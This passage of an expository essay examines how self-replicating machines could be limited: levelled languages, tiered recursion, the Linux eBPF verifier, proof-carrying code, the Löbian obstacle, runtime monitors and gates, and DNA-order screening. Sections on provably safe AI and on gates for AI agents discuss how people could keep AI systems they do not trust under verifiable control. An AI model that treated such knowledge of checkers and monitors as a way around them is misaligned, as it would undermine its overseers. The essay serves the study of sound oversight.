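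Finite lineages don't guarantee a finite number of machines, since the depot above makes harvesters for ever, but they do slow the growth. Suppose a factory builds one depot a day, and each depot builds one harvester a day from the next day on. After 100 days there are 100 depots and 4,950 harvesters. If the factory instead built one copy of itself a day, and every copy did the same, there would be 2¹⁰⁰ factories after 100 days, if there were enough materials. Also capping the number of products per machine makes the total finite. If each machine can build at most ten others, a level-5 factory has at most 10 + 100 + 1,000 + 10,000 + 100,000 = 111,110 descendants.

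Listing every type can be tedious if a company wants a long line of nearly identical factories. The language could instead let a machine carry its level as a number, and allow the instruction "build FACTORY with my level minus one", which does nothing at level 0. The proof still holds, provided no machine can reset its number. Ellery and Eiben, in *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?*, suggest a similar counter for self-replicating machines on the Moon, modeled on the Hayflick limit, the number of times that ordinary human cells can divide.

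### Tiers in the theory of recursion

Logicians have used falling numbers to control calculation since the early 1990s. In tiered recursion, each input and output of a function has a number called its tier. A recursive definition gives the function's value at n + 1 in terms of its value at n. *On tiered small jump operators* (2009) states a ramification principle, which requires n to have a strictly higher tier than the function's value.

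For example, one can double n by starting from zero and adding two n times. This is acceptable if n has tier 1 and the result has tier 0. Calculating 2ⁿ by starting from one and doubling the result n times is not acceptable, because doubling needs an input of a higher tier than its output and so can't take its own output as its next input. One can see this from the text of the definition without calculating anything.

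*Pointers in Recursion* (2019) attributes tiered recursion to Daniel Leivant, and a related scheme with two tiers to Stephen Bellantoni and Stephen Cook. Two tiers are enough to express exactly the functions a computer can calculate in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps is bounded by some fixed power of the input's length. *General Ramified Recurrence is Sound for Polynomial Time* (2010) extends the polynomial-time guarantee to functions on tree-shaped data.

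A tier limits how long a calculation can take and a level limits how many generations a machine can start, but both work the same way. The author numbers the parts, and a checker confirms that the numbers decrease wherever something could otherwise use its own output as input. Tiered recursion is encouraging for the restricted-language view because every function in the class it is meant to capture can still be written, although a programmer may have to write it in an unfamiliar way.

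### The verifier in the Linux kernel

The Linux extensions are programs for a system called eBPF. They run inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, and do jobs such as filtering network traffic. *eBPF Security in the Wild* (2026) describes the verifier, which checks these programs, as the primary security boundary for them.

*eBPF verifier*, in the Linux kernel documentation, describes a two-step check of programs. The verifier first examines how control can pass between instructions, and rejects programs that contain loops or unreachable instructions. Later kernels also accept some loops that the verifier can follow to their end. The verifier then simulates every possible path from the first instruction, recording what kind of value each register holds. For instance, if a program adds two memory addresses, the verifier records that the sum is not a valid address, and rejects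 the program if it later uses the sum as an address.

Like other program analysers, the verifier uses rough descriptions of the values a program handles. Vishwanathan, Narayana and Nagarakatte (2026), in *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier*, explain that it keeps four ranges and a pattern of known and unknown bits for each register. Suppose a register holds some number from 5 to 15, and the program tests whether that number is greater than 10. The verifier follows one path with the range 11 to 15 and another with the range 5 to 10. It checks at most a million instructions, and the program runs only if every path has passed by then.

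Whether the verifier accepts a program depends on how the program is written as well as on what it does. *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections* (2026) describes a correct program that only adds one to a number and keeps the last bit. When the program is compiled without optimisation, the machine code no longer shows that one value is an address, and the verifier rejects it. *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex* (2025) examines 72 changes that programmers made to safe programs to get them past the verifier.

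A wrong refusal can also do damage. Suppose a register's range is 0 to 15, but its bit pattern shows it holds exactly 15, and the program tests whether it is at most 10. An older version of the verifier checked only the range, so it followed the path for values of at most 10, which the program could never take. On that path the range became 0 to 10, which contradicted the bit pattern, and combining the two gave an impossible range from 15 to 10. The verifier then discarded its information about the register and continued, so it could refuse the program because of code that would never run. Vishwanathan and colleagues report that such errors persisted for more than three years. In one incident, the verifier refused valid programs belonging to Cilium, a networking tool, after a computer restarted, and an entire cluster of computers lost its connections.

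Researchers had already proved that the verifier's rules for arithmetic and jumps were sound, but their proof assumed that at least one value always fits all the descriptions of a register. On a path the program can never take, no value does. Vishwanathan and colleagues add a fast test for such contradictions so that the verifier can drop the path. The test increases the verifier's work by about 1.5%.

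The eBPF verifier is complicated because programmers want to write fairly ordinary code, and the verifier has to work out why that code is safe. In the levelled language, the company does part of that work by choosing the levels, and the checker does little more than compare numbers. The checker is therefore much easier to get right, but safety then depends more on the three features of the language. An eBPF program can act only through the kernel's own instructions, whereas a factory program that can freely move arms and welding equipment can assemble a forbidden machine without using a build instruction.

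### Keeping instructions and parts out of reach

Engineers have proposed restrictions on hardware that would help with this. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) describes two. In the broadcast architecture, the machines carry no blueprints and follow instructions from a central transmitter. Freitas and Merkle compare this to a living cell, where ribosomes make proteins from instructions that messenger molecules carry from the nucleus, and production stops if something blocks the messengers. In the vitamin architecture, the machines depend on a part or material that they can't make. Freitas and Merkle call both architectures inherently safe because an operator can physically separate the machines from something they need.

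A machine that works from broadcast instructions builds nothing without the signal, but with it the machine may be a universal constructor that receives its tape by radio. The inspector can therefore concentrate on the transmitter's program and require the company to write it in the levelled language. This works only if nothing else can send the same signals and no machine keeps a copy of them. Sitaker (2016), in *Approaches to limiting self-replication*, counts it as an advantage that no robot ever contains the full construction program. Giving robots little memory does not prevent copying, because a robot that can lay girders could record the broadcast piece by piece outside its body, just as von Neumann's machine stored its instructions in a chain of girders.

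The vitamin architecture lets an inspector work out a limit from a parts list. If every builder needs one chip from outside (the vitamin), and no machine can make the chip or take it out of a working builder for reuse, the machines can never produce more builders than the number of chips supplied, whatever their control programs do. But deciding whether any descendant could make the chip raises the inspector's original question again, unless no arrangement of the machines could produce it.

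Chemical elements meet this condition, and Ellery and Eiben rely on them. They want self-replicating machines to build a lunar base, with each machine producing two others in every generation, for a population of about two million after 13 generations. They propose six safeguards:

| Safeguard | What it denies the machines |
|---|---|
| A central factory makes all the machines | The ability to build one another |
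| Salt comes only from Earth | Sodium and chlorine, which are scarce on the Moon |
| Certain metals come only from a lunar depot | Tungsten, nickel, cobalt and selenium |
| The neural networks have fixed weights | Learning during operation |
| Radios can receive but not transmit | Pooled computing power |
| Error-correcting codes protect the instructions | Evolution |

The central factory is closest to the level rule, because it builds machines that can't build their equals. Freitas and Merkle recommend the same division for medicine, with a factory that can replicate kept in a controlled place to produce simpler devices that can't. But Ellery and Eiben reject the central factory as impractical for the Moon, since it gives up the exponential growth that makes self-replication attractive. They would keep the two supply restrictions as kill switches, though the supply points could become bottlenecks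 as the population grows, and the salt restriction would not work on Mars.

Fixed weights keep the control program the same as the one the inspector read, which the proof for the levelled language assumes. But Ellery and Eiben point out that the networks may need some adjustment because hardware varies from one machine to the next. They doubt that anyone can fully control machines that learn and evolve, and argue that partial control is worse than none because it creates an illusion of control.

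Sitaker also suggests having machines of type A build only type B, and type B build only type A. Growth is then impossible unless the construction programs and materials for both types are available at once, so an owner can prevent it by supplying those for only one type at a time. The levelled language rules this pair out, since each type would need a higher level than the other. Restricting supply may well work, but it depends on what the owner does after the inspection.

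The closest physical counterpart to the levelled language is a scheme described in a forum post. *Keeping self-replicating nanobots in check* proposes that tiny self-replicating robots should never copy their own instructions. Each would download them from a higher-level "master" robot, whose own instructions are in a different format and can only produce ordinary copies. A master would get its instructions from a still higher master, and so on. No copy could then produce another at its own level, so damaged instructions could spread downwards but could not reproduce themselves. The masters at the top would be large and few, and therefore easier to watch.

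In reply, Thomas Kwa argued that error correction would be enough. Computer memory with error-correcting codes already has an error rate about a billionth that of human DNA, and a checksum, a short number calculated from the instructions, can expose almost any remaining change. The author agreed and added a note that the hierarchy was probably unnecessary. Another commenter objected that the hierarchy only shifts the risk to the masters, which could themselves run away.

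The concession is reasonable if the only danger is accidental damage. A checksum confirms that a machine has received the instructions its designer wrote, and it would protect a plan for endless self-copying as well as any other. The hierarchy limits what even undamaged instructions can do, so it remains useful against a company that intends to break the rule or has misunderstood its own design.

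## The view that the builder should supply a proof

In the levelled language, the company chooses the levels and the inspector only compares them. This division of labour can go much further if the company may write its design in any language but must also submit a mathematical proof that the design obeys the level rule. The inspector checks the proof and refuses any design without a valid one.

### Finding a proof and checking one

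A formal proof is a list of statements. Each one is either an axiom or follows from earlier statements by one of a fixed set of rules, and the last one is the theorem. To check the proof, a program goes down the list and compares each line with the rule it cites. This takes no insight, and it always finishes because the list is finite.

Finding a proof can be far harder than checking one. No computer program can work out from a theorem's length how long its shortest proof might be, so someone who has searched for a year doesn't know whether a longer search would find a proof or whether none exists. Pérez-Acle says that certificates in general are quick to check, but that the search for one may never end.

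People who hold this view want the company to search for the proof because it is usually more capable than the inspector. It knows why it expects the design to comply, and it may have larger computers and years to work on the problem. It can also change the design if it can't find a proof. For example, a company that can't prove Goldbach's conjecture can alter the Goldbach factory to shut down instead of copying itself when it finds a counterexample, so that proving compliance requires no number theory.

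Some compliant designs must lack a proof, since no kind of certificate covers them all. One example is a factory that searches every proof from the inspector's axioms and copies itself if it finds a proof that it complies. Finding such a proof would make the factory copy itself, so the proof's conclusion would be false. If the axioms prove only true statements about machines, the factory therefore searches forever and complies, but nobody can prove from those axioms that it does. Pérez-Acle uses a similar design to show that any sound set of checkable rules that is n bits long leaves out some compliant program of about n bits.

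### Proof-carrying code

Computer scientists developed this arrangement in the 1990s for operating systems that run programs from strangers. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, called it proof-carrying code. It works in four steps:

1. The authors of the operating system publish a safety policy. It sets out which operations are dangerous, what must be true before each one, what a program may assume when it starts, and which rules a proof may use.
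2. A generator reads the program and writes a logical statement, the proof obligation. If someone can prove this statement, the program never performs a dangerous operation in an unsafe situation.
3. The program's author finds a proof and attaches it to the program.
4. The operating system generates the obligation again from the code it has received, and a small checker goes through the proof.

If the proof is valid, the program can run at full speed with no further checks.

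In one of their examples, the operating system keeps a table in which each entry consists of a tag and, eight bytes further on, a piece of data. A user's program may read both, but may change the data only if the tag is not zero. The program starts with the address of the tag, r. It reads the data at r + 8, reads the tag at r + 8 − 8, adds one to the data and, if the tag is not zero, writes the result back to r + 8. (The roundabout address for the tag is deliberate, to imitate code that someone has optimised by hand.)

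The generator works backwards from the last instruction and adds a condition for each read or write. The resulting obligation has three parts:

- the program may read address r + 8;
- the program may read address r + 8 − 8;
- if the tag at r + 8 − 8 is not zero, the program may write to r + 8.

The policy guarantees that the program may read r and r + 8, and that it may write to r + 8 if the tag at r is not zero. The proof only has to show that r + 8 − 8 = r. Even this needs a rule, because arithmetic in a 64-bit register wraps round to zero after 2⁶⁴ − 1. The rule applies to any r from 0 to 2⁶⁴ − 1, and the policy guarantees that r is in this range. Checking the whole proof took 1.4 milliseconds.

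Nobody has to trust the author or protect the file in transit. If someone changes the code, the operating system will normally generate a different obligation, which the old proof doesn't fit. If the proof still fits, the altered program is safe too.

Necula and Lee tested the method on packet filters, small programs that pick out the network messages an application wants to receive. They measured these results on a computer with a 175 MHz processor:

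| Messages the filter accepts | Instructions | Size of code and proof | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All internet messages | 8 | 385 bytes | 0.78 ms |
| Those from one network | 15 | 516 bytes | 1.07 ms |
| Those between two networks | 47 | 1,024 bytes | 2.35 ms |
| Those for one destination port | 28 | 814 bytes | 1.71 ms |

The researchers' theorem prover, which they called a toy, took 5 to 10 seconds to find a proof, thousands of times as long as it took to check one. Sometimes the prover got stuck and a programmer had to add a fact about arithmetic. The checker was about five pages of code. The filters ran about ten times as fast as equivalent ones for the BSD Packet Filter (the ancestor of eBPF), which checked every memory access as a filter ran. For one filter, the time saved exceeded the time spent checking the proof after 1,200 messages, or little more than a second of traffic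 on the network they recorded.

These filters contain no loops. *Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) extended the method to a program that adds up the numbers in a list. The generator can't trace the loop for every possible list, so the program's author has to supply an invariant, a condition that holds on every pass through the loop. The author must then prove that the condition does hold and that it guarantees whatever the policy requires at the end. The complete file was 730 bytes, including 60 bytes of code and 420 of proof, and checking it took 1.9 milliseconds.

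Necula doubted that people could verify realistic programs this way after writing them. He expected more from compilers, which already have the information needed to show that their output is safe and could produce the proof while translating the program. By the time Necula wrote a textbook chapter on the subject, also called *Proof-Carrying Code*, a version of the system had handled very large programs. Its policy for the Java language had about 150 proof rules, and the operating system's owner had to trust all of them. The chapter also describes a version in which the owner has to trust far less, but the program's author must supply much more detailed proofs.

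### What a builder would have to prove

A safety policy for the level rule would treat building as the dangerous operation. The company chooses an invariant for each design and proves four things:

1. Start: the invariant holds when the machine is switched on.
2. Step: if the invariant holds before a step of the control program, it holds afterwards, whatever orders arrive.
3. Build: if the invariant holds and the machine builds something, the product has a lower level than its builder, and the product's own invariant holds when it starts.
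4. Descent: levels can't go down for ever.

The inspector can settle the last point in advance by requiring levels to be whole numbers from 0 upwards. Positive fractions would not work, because a lineage could have levels 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on without end. Pairs of whole numbers would work if they were ordered by the first number and then by the second, as words in a dictionary are ordered by their letters. A machine of level (1, 0) could then build one of level (0, n) for any n, and the levels of that machine's descendants would have to count down from there.

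Here is a small factory whose control program calculates the level of each product:

```
PLANT(k), level k
    j = k
    repeat for ever:
        wait for an order
        if j > 0:
            j = j - 1
            build PLANT(j)
```

A plant of level 5 responds to its first five orders by building plants of levels 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, and ignores all later orders. The levelled language can't express this, because its build instructions must name a fixed type or subtract one from the machine's own level. For the proof, the company chooses the invariant that whenever the plant is waiting for an order, j is a whole number and 0 ≤ j ≤ k. All the obligations are then easy:

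| Obligation | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Start | If k ≥ 0, then 0 ≤ k ≤ k | j starts out equal to k |
| Step, if j = 0 | 0 ≤ j ≤ k still holds | j does not change |
| Step, if j > 0 | If 0 < j ≤ k, then 0 ≤ j − 1 ≤ k | A positive whole number is at least 1 |
| Build | If 0 < j ≤ k, then 0 ≤ j − 1 < k | j − 1 is less than j, which is at most k |
| Descent | Levels can't go down for ever | They are whole numbers from 0 upwards |

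The product is a PLANT with j − 1 in place of k. Since j − 1 is at least 0, the product's invariant holds when it starts. The proof works for every k, so it covers all the descendants too. The company could also prove that a plant of level k and all its descendants number at most 2ᵏ, which is 32 for level 5.

If a programmer swaps the last two lines, the plant builds PLANT(j) first and subtracts one from j afterwards. The start and step obligations don't change, but the build obligation becomes "if 0 < j ≤ k, then j < k", which is false when j = k. At the first order j does equal k, so a plant of level 5 builds another plant of level 5, which does the same at its own first order. The company can't fix the proof by choosing a different invariant, because any invariant has to hold at the start, when j equals k.

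The proof takes for granted that the machine builds only through the build instruction and that the physical product matches its design.

### Proofs for the Linux kernel

An inspector could run a quick general check first and ask for a proof only where that check is inconclusive. Hao Sun and Zhendong Su built such a system for the eBPF verifier in *Prove It to the Kernel* (2025), and Sun (2025) then submitted it to the Linux developers as a series of patches.

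Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte (2026), in *Keel*, explain the idea with a program that writes two records one after the other into an 800-byte space. The first record takes up u bytes, where u is from 0 to 800. The second starts at byte u and can be at most 800 − u bytes long, so it always ends by byte 800. But the verifier keeps a separate range for each value. It calculates that the starting point and the length can each be from 0 to 800, adds the two ranges, and rejects the program because the second record could reach byte 1,600, even though the program is safe.

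At this point, the verifier in Sun and Su's system goes back through the instructions that led to the problem and writes down exactly what they calculate, with u as an unknown. From this it forms the condition under which the program would go wrong, which here is that u is between 0 and 800 and u + (800 − u) is greater than 800. The verifier pauses and sends the condition to an ordinary program outside the kernel, which uses a solver called cvc5 to look for a proof that the condition can never be true. If the solver finds one, the kernel checks it and the verifier continues with the corrected information.

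The proof for the two records is 852 bytes long and has 33 steps. Most of the steps deal with conversions between 32-bit and 64-bit numbers. The essential step rewrites u + (800 − u) as 800. The condition then requires 800 to be greater than 800, which is a contradiction.

The kernel doesn't have to rely on the solver, which has more than 500,000 lines of code, being correct, because if the solver is wrong, its proof should fail the check. The checker has about 5,000 lines and goes through the proof once from beginning to end, applying 50 kinds of rule. Sun reports that the system could verify 403 of 512 programs that the verifier had rejected. The proofs ranged from 168 bytes to 8.4 megabytes, and the largest took up to about 3 seconds to check.

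The ordinary verifier had already rejected all 512 of these programs, so they don't represent everything people write for the kernel. Sun later explained that he started with 1,588 compiled files, many from the same source code, and kept those that made the verifier perform different analyses. The result shows that most of the verifier's wrong rejections in this collection could be avoided with modest overhead.

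Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in the original checker, wrote a replacement called Keel, and proved in Lean that Keel accepts a certificate only if the condition is impossible. They also proved that its running time grows at most in proportion to the size of its input, so nobody can stall the kernel with a proof that takes too long to check. Another group, which presented its plans at the Linux Plumbers Conference (2026), is designing a restricted language for certificates, with a fixed set of reasoning steps and explicit limits on the checker's work.

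A factory inspector could use the same combination. If a program analyser shows only that the factory's next product has a level between 0 and 7, the inspector could ask the company to prove that the level is never 5, 6 or 7.

### Machines that approve their successors

A universal constructor can't meet the build obligation, because its owner could load a tape that describes a forbidden machine. But the company might add a gate that lets the constructor build a machine only if the tape also contains a valid proof that the machine and all its descendants will comply. The constructor would then be an inspector itself, and could approve designs that nobody had thought of when it was built.

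In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) proposed a program that treats changes to itself in this way. It starts with a method for solving problems and a routine that searches for proofs. Its axioms describe its hardware, its own code, the available information about its surroundings, and a measure of success. When it proves that switching to a particular new program would bring more success than continuing unchanged, it switches. The new program may replace any part of the old one, including the proof-search routine.

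"Continuing unchanged" includes the chance of finding an even better change later, so a proof that switching now is better also shows that it isn't worth waiting. Schmidhuber concludes that every switch is the best one available, given the axioms and the original search method. He accepts that the machine must ignore improvements it can't prove, but thinks this matters little because people couldn't do much with them either. He overlooks that engineers regularly adopt improvements after successful trials, without any proof.

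A more serious difficulty appears when the new program will approve further changes by itself. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) named it the Löbian obstacle in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. Suppose factory A uses a set of axioms T, and wants to build factory B, which has a gate that accepts any design with a proof from the same axioms. Before A can build B, it has to prove that B will build only compliant machines. A knows that B will build a machine only if T proves that the machine complies. So for every design x that B might receive, A needs the statement

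*if T proves that x complies, then x complies.*

T usually can't prove this, even though it looks harmless. Let x be a factory that openly copies itself. T can easily prove that x does not comply, so for this x the statement amounts to saying that T never proves that x complies. An inconsistent set of axioms proves everything, so if T does not prove this claim, T must be consistent. A would therefore have to prove from T that T is consistent, which Gödel's theorem rules out if T is consistent.

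Löb's theorem, from 1955, extends this to every statement φ. If T proves "if T proves φ, then φ", then T already proves φ. Suppose "φ is false" is added to T's axioms. The enlarged set proves that T does not prove φ, which is equivalent to proving its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, the enlarged set must then be inconsistent, so "φ is false" contradicts T, and T proves φ. A can therefore trust B's future proofs only about designs that T can prove compliant, and A would have to do B's work in advance to know which designs those are.

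The obstacle doesn't affect an inspector who receives a proof for each design. An inspector who accepts T can follow the proof line by line and accept its conclusion without needing to believe in general that everything T proves is true. The difficulty arises only when someone approves a gate before anyone has seen the proofs that will pass through it.

Even then, a gate can use weaker rules than the axioms that justify it. For example, Keel's 50 kinds of rule for reasoning about bits are far weaker than the logic of Lean, in which Cai and colleagues proved them sound. Similarly, the proof that the levelled language works needs only elementary arithmetic. So a factory could be allowed to build anything that passes the levelled language's check, and the company could prove in advance that this is safe.

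A gate that accepts general proofs is also possible if each builder has stronger axioms than its products. Let T₀ be the basic axioms, and form T₁, T₂ and so on as Myhill did, where each set adds the axiom that the previous one is consistent. A factory that uses T₁ can accept every proof from T₀ that a design complies. Suppose T₀ proved that a design complies and the design broke the rule. The violation would happen after finitely many steps, and T₀ can prove the result of any finite simulation. T₀ would then also prove that the design breaks the rule, so it would be inconsistent, which contradicts the axiom added in T₁.

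In this scheme a factory of level 5 would reason with T₅ and might build one of level 3 that reasons with T₃. The supply of stronger axioms eventually runs out, but the level rule requires the lineage to end anyway. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted an AI system that could keep improving itself indefinitely without losing strength, and for that purpose the finite supply is a severe limit. In Myhill's line of machines, the children have stronger axioms than their parents, so the parents can't use this method to prove that their children's reasoning can be trusted.

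Other partial remedies give up certainty. *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (Christiano, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2013) showed that a system that assigns probabilities to statements can describe its own probabilities to within any margin of error, however small. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant and colleagues, 2016) presented an algorithm that learns to trust its own later probabilities. Neither result would let a factory prove that its successor will never break a rule.

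Complete trust in successors would also cause what Yudkowsky (2013) called the procrastination paradox. Suppose a machine has to make sure a button gets pressed at some point, and it is sure that its successor will press it. It can then leave the button alone, and so can each successor, so the button never gets pressed. The level rule avoids this paradox because it only forbids building certain things, and a line of machines that puts everything off builds none of them.

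### Provably safe AI

In *Provably Safe Systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) want to apply the idea behind proof-carrying code to powerful AI. They expect AI systems to become much better than people at writing programs and proving things about them. People could then use an AI system they don't trust, because a simple checker would accept its programs only with a valid proof. They argue that this control doesn't depend on people being cleverer than the AI, since no amount of intelligence lets a machine do something mathematically impossible. They would extend the principle to hardware, with chips that run code only if it comes with a proof that it meets stated conditions. Because neural networks are very hard to analyse directly, they suggest extracting what a network has learned and rewriting it as ordinary, verifiable code.

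*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a broader family of proposals that all have three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a certificate that the system satisfies the specification according to the world model. The certificate may be an ordinary proof or a proven upper limit on the probability of harm.

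The small factory has all three components. Its world model is the assumption that "build PLANT(j)" produces a plant with the number j, its specification is the level rule, and its certificate is the table of obligations. This case is easy because the model and the specification each fit on one line. For a general-purpose AI system, someone would have to model the people and institutions it deals with, and define harm. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that both tasks are hard, and suggest starting with narrower uses, where people can describe the relevant part of the world well enough.

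In 2024 the British research agency ARIA launched Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme based on this approach, with Dalrymple as director. ARIA planned for AI systems to help people write world models and specifications. The systems would then produce controllers for specific tasks, such as balancing an electricity grid, along with certificates that a person or program could check.

By the end of 2026, Tegmark and Omohundro's expectation about proofs looked much more plausible than it had in 2023, because AI systems could write long formal proofs themselves. The best-known earlier success, the verification of the seL4 operating-system kernel, took specialists about 20 person-years for roughly 10,000 lines of code. World models and specifications had advanced less, and the companies that release general-purpose AI models still relied on testing and monitoring. The approach is most practical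 for software that an AI system writes. For an extension to the Linux kernel, for example, the kernel's instructions already provide a precise model and its safety rules provide a precise specification, so a checker like Keel can treat the AI's code like code from any other untrusted author.

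## The view that each machine should be checked when it is built

A company may be unable to prove that its factory will comply, and the inspector may be unable to determine whether it will, because both are trying to predict everything the factory will ever build. The inspector could instead let the factory run any control program, provided that a gate holds each finished machine, switched off, until a check has established its level. If the level is too high, the machine never leaves the gate and the company has to dismantle it.

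With such a gate, an inspector can license the Goldbach factory without knowing whether the conjecture is true. The harvesters pass, and if the controller ever finds a counterexample and builds a copy of the factory, the copy gets no further than the gate. (The law then has to count a machine as built only when it leaves the gate.)

### What a monitor can enforce

The theory behind this approach comes from computer security. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, studied mechanisms that watch a program as it runs and stop it when its next step would break a rule. Firewalls work this way, and so do operating systems that check every attempt to open a file. Such a monitor has a record of what the program has done and can see what it is about to do, but has no information about what it will do later. Schneider showed that monitors can enforce only safety properties, which are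 rules that meet three conditions:

- The rule judges each run of the program on its own, without comparing it with other possible runs.
- Once a run has broken the rule, nothing the program does later can put that right.
- Every violation shows up after finitely many steps.

"Never release a forbidden machine" meets all three. "Publish nothing that depends on a secret" fails the first, because checking it requires comparing runs with different secrets. "Make at least ten harvesters" fails the second, because a factory that has made nine can still make another. "Fill every order eventually" fails the third. In general, a monitor can block a program's actions but can't force it to act. In one of Schneider's examples, a monitor prevents a paid seller from doing anything except providing the service, but the seller can still do nothing.

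A monitor also can't enforce some safety properties. Schneider mentions the rule that nobody may wait more than a set number of seconds for a resource, which a monitor can't enforce because time keeps passing even after it stops the program. A monitor that can only shut a program down also can't enforce a rule against shutting down, which would matter if the factory were cooling a reactor.

*Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) compares monitors with two other mechanisms, static checks and rewriters. A static check reads a program and accepts or rejects it before it runs, as the factory inspector has done so far. A rewriter changes the program before it runs so that it always obeys the rule. If the original program already obeyed the rule, the new one must behave equivalently. For example, a rewriter could insert a level check before every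 build instruction in a control program. It doesn't have to determine whether the original program would ever break the rule, because the added checks never stop a program that wouldn't.

Rewriters can enforce some rules that monitors can't. Hamlen and colleagues describe a directory that contains a file whose existence is secret. Programs may list the directory, but each must behave exactly as it would if the file were not there. A monitor would have to compare two runs, one with the file and one without, which might do the same things at different speeds. A rewriter can give every program a list that omits the file.

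No rewriter can enforce the rule that there must be at least one order the factory would finish. Suppose one could, without changing which orders a factory finishes if it already obeys the rule. Given any factory F, build a second factory F′ that takes an order for F and a number i. F′ simulates F on that order for i steps, finishes if F has finished by then, and otherwise loops for ever. The rewritten F′ must finish some order, and a search will find one. If F finishes the corresponding order within the given number of steps, F obeys the rule. If it doesn't, the rewriter has changed which orders F′ finishes, so F′ broke the rule, and therefore F breaks it too. This procedure would decide whether any given factory ever finishes an order, which is undecidable.

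The table shows which mechanisms can stop every violation of a rule while leaving compliant factories alone.

| Rule | Static check | Monitor | Rewriter |
|---|---|---|---|
| The factory shuts down within 100 steps | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The factory never builds a forbidden machine | No | Yes | Yes |
| The factory behaves as if the secret file did not exist | No | No | Yes |
| There is some order the factory would finish | No | No | No |

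The second row is consistent with the theorem about inspectors, who have to determine from a design whether a forbidden build will ever happen. A monitor only has to determine whether the present build is forbidden. Pérez-Acle notes that a monitor changes what happens when the program runs and gives no verdict on the program as written. The monitored factory complies even if nobody finds out whether it would have complied without the monitor.

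### A gate in every machine

Schneider's monitors depend on some assumptions about the program they watch. The monitor must be able to stop it and must see every relevant step, and the program must be unable to tamper with the monitor. For machines that build machines, these become three conditions:

1. Some procedure that always finishes can read a machine's level from the finished machine, for instance by counting its parts.
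2. A machine can release its products only through its gate, and can't alter or remove the gate.
3. The gate releases a product that can build only if that product has a working gate of its own.

The third condition seems to require a prediction, since whether a product can build anything depends on its behaviour. The gate can avoid predicting by requiring a gate in every product that is not on a fixed list of exceptions, such as spoons and crates. It must also be able to recognise a working gate. No general procedure can decide whether two programs always do the same thing, but it is easy to check whether their texts are identical. So the gate should accept only a standard model, mounted in the standard place between the controller and the tools, with a program identical to its own.

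These conditions are enough to enforce the level rule. Suppose the first machine has level L and a working gate. The claim is that every machine in generation n has a level of at most L − n and, if it can build, a working gate. This is true for n = 0, because generation 0 contains only the first machine.

Now suppose the claim is true for generation n, and that a machine x in that generation builds y. By the second condition, y came out through x's gate. By the first, the gate read y's level correctly and released y only because that level was lower than x's. So y's level is at most L − (n + 1). By the third condition, y has a working gate if it can build. The claim is therefore true for generation n + 1, and by induction for every generation. Since no level is below 0, generation L + 1 is empty, and a lineage contains at most L + 1 machines.

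The proof makes no assumption about the control programs, so the company can rewrite them every day. It can even use a universal constructor and load any tape. The levelled language and the proof obligations don't allow this without a further restriction. If the tape describes a forbidden machine, the constructor wastes time and materials.

The gate also limits the damage from some programming errors. The level-5 plant whose programmer swapped two lines tries to build another level-5 plant at its first order. If the gate blocks that product and lets the program continue, the plant subtracts one from its counter and fills the next four orders with plants of levels 4, 3, 2 and 1, so the company loses one plant. A monitor that shuts down the offending program, as Schneider's do, would close the plant at its first order.

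However, the proof assumes that a machine's level stays the same after its release. If levels count parts, a machine that adds parts to itself raises its level without building a new machine. Two machines can also build a third together, each making half of it. The gate therefore has to treat any assembly of parts into a machine as a build, including a machine's additions to itself, and a machine built by several others must have a lower level than each of them.

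Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, gives a general test for gates of this kind. He studies gates that must allow or block each action by an AI agent, such as sending email or moving money, before it becomes irreversible. If a rule can be satisfied at all, such a gate can stop every violation without blocking any compliant action if and only if the rule is a safety property and the gate can always tell from the record so far whether the rule has been kept. Some rules require the gate to keep a record. For example, to limit how much an agent pays each recipient in a day, the gate must keep a running total for each recipient. A limit of ten products per machine needs a counter that goes up to ten, while the level rule needs only the builder's own level. Schneider points out that monitors used together enforce all their rules at once, so an inspector could add a product limit without redesigning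 the gate.

### Levels that depend on later products

If "level" means generation rank, a gate may not be able to determine it. For example, suppose a harvester has no gate and will copy itself if some program P stops. The inspector can examine every part of the harvester, but its rank still depends on whether P stops. Having the finished machine doesn't help, because the inspector already had its complete design.

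Hamlen and colleagues analyse a similar difficulty. A service lends a resource to one program at a time and can't take it back. When a program signals that it has finished with the resource, the service lends it to another. The signal must be true. To check it when it is sent, a monitor would have to predict whether the program will ever use the resource again, which is as hard as the halting problem. The monitor could instead wait until a program uses the resource after sending the signal. This catches every violation, but by then two programs may be using the resource at once.

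An inspector who waits for the harvester to start copying itself has the same problem. The violation will be obvious then, but the harvester may be in a distant field with nobody there to stop it.

A gate inside the harvester solves this problem. The harvester's level can then be a number stored in its gate, like the labels in the levelled language. If the number is 3, the gate releases only machines whose gates store 2 or less, so the harvester's generation rank can't exceed 3, whatever P does. The factory's gate only has to read the harvester's number. Prediction is still needed for any product that can't carry a gate, perhaps because it is too small, or whose owner could remove the gate.

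### Screening DNA orders and printer files

Two existing practices check individual items in roughly this way, although they examine a description before anything is made. The older one is the screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which companies make from a sequence that the customer sends as text. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* describes how the company compares the sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins, looks into the customer, and then fills, delays or rejects the order. DNA is an extreme case of a product without a gate. A virus made from a synthetic genome can multiply, and nothing in it will check the copies, so the check on the original order has to be enough.

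Screening was voluntary in the United States until the government issued a national policy on 5 November 2026. 王 (2026) reports in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (*China Science Daily*) that federally funded researchers will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from approved suppliers, which must verify their customers and screen orders. The requirements take effect in stages over 340 days. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress.

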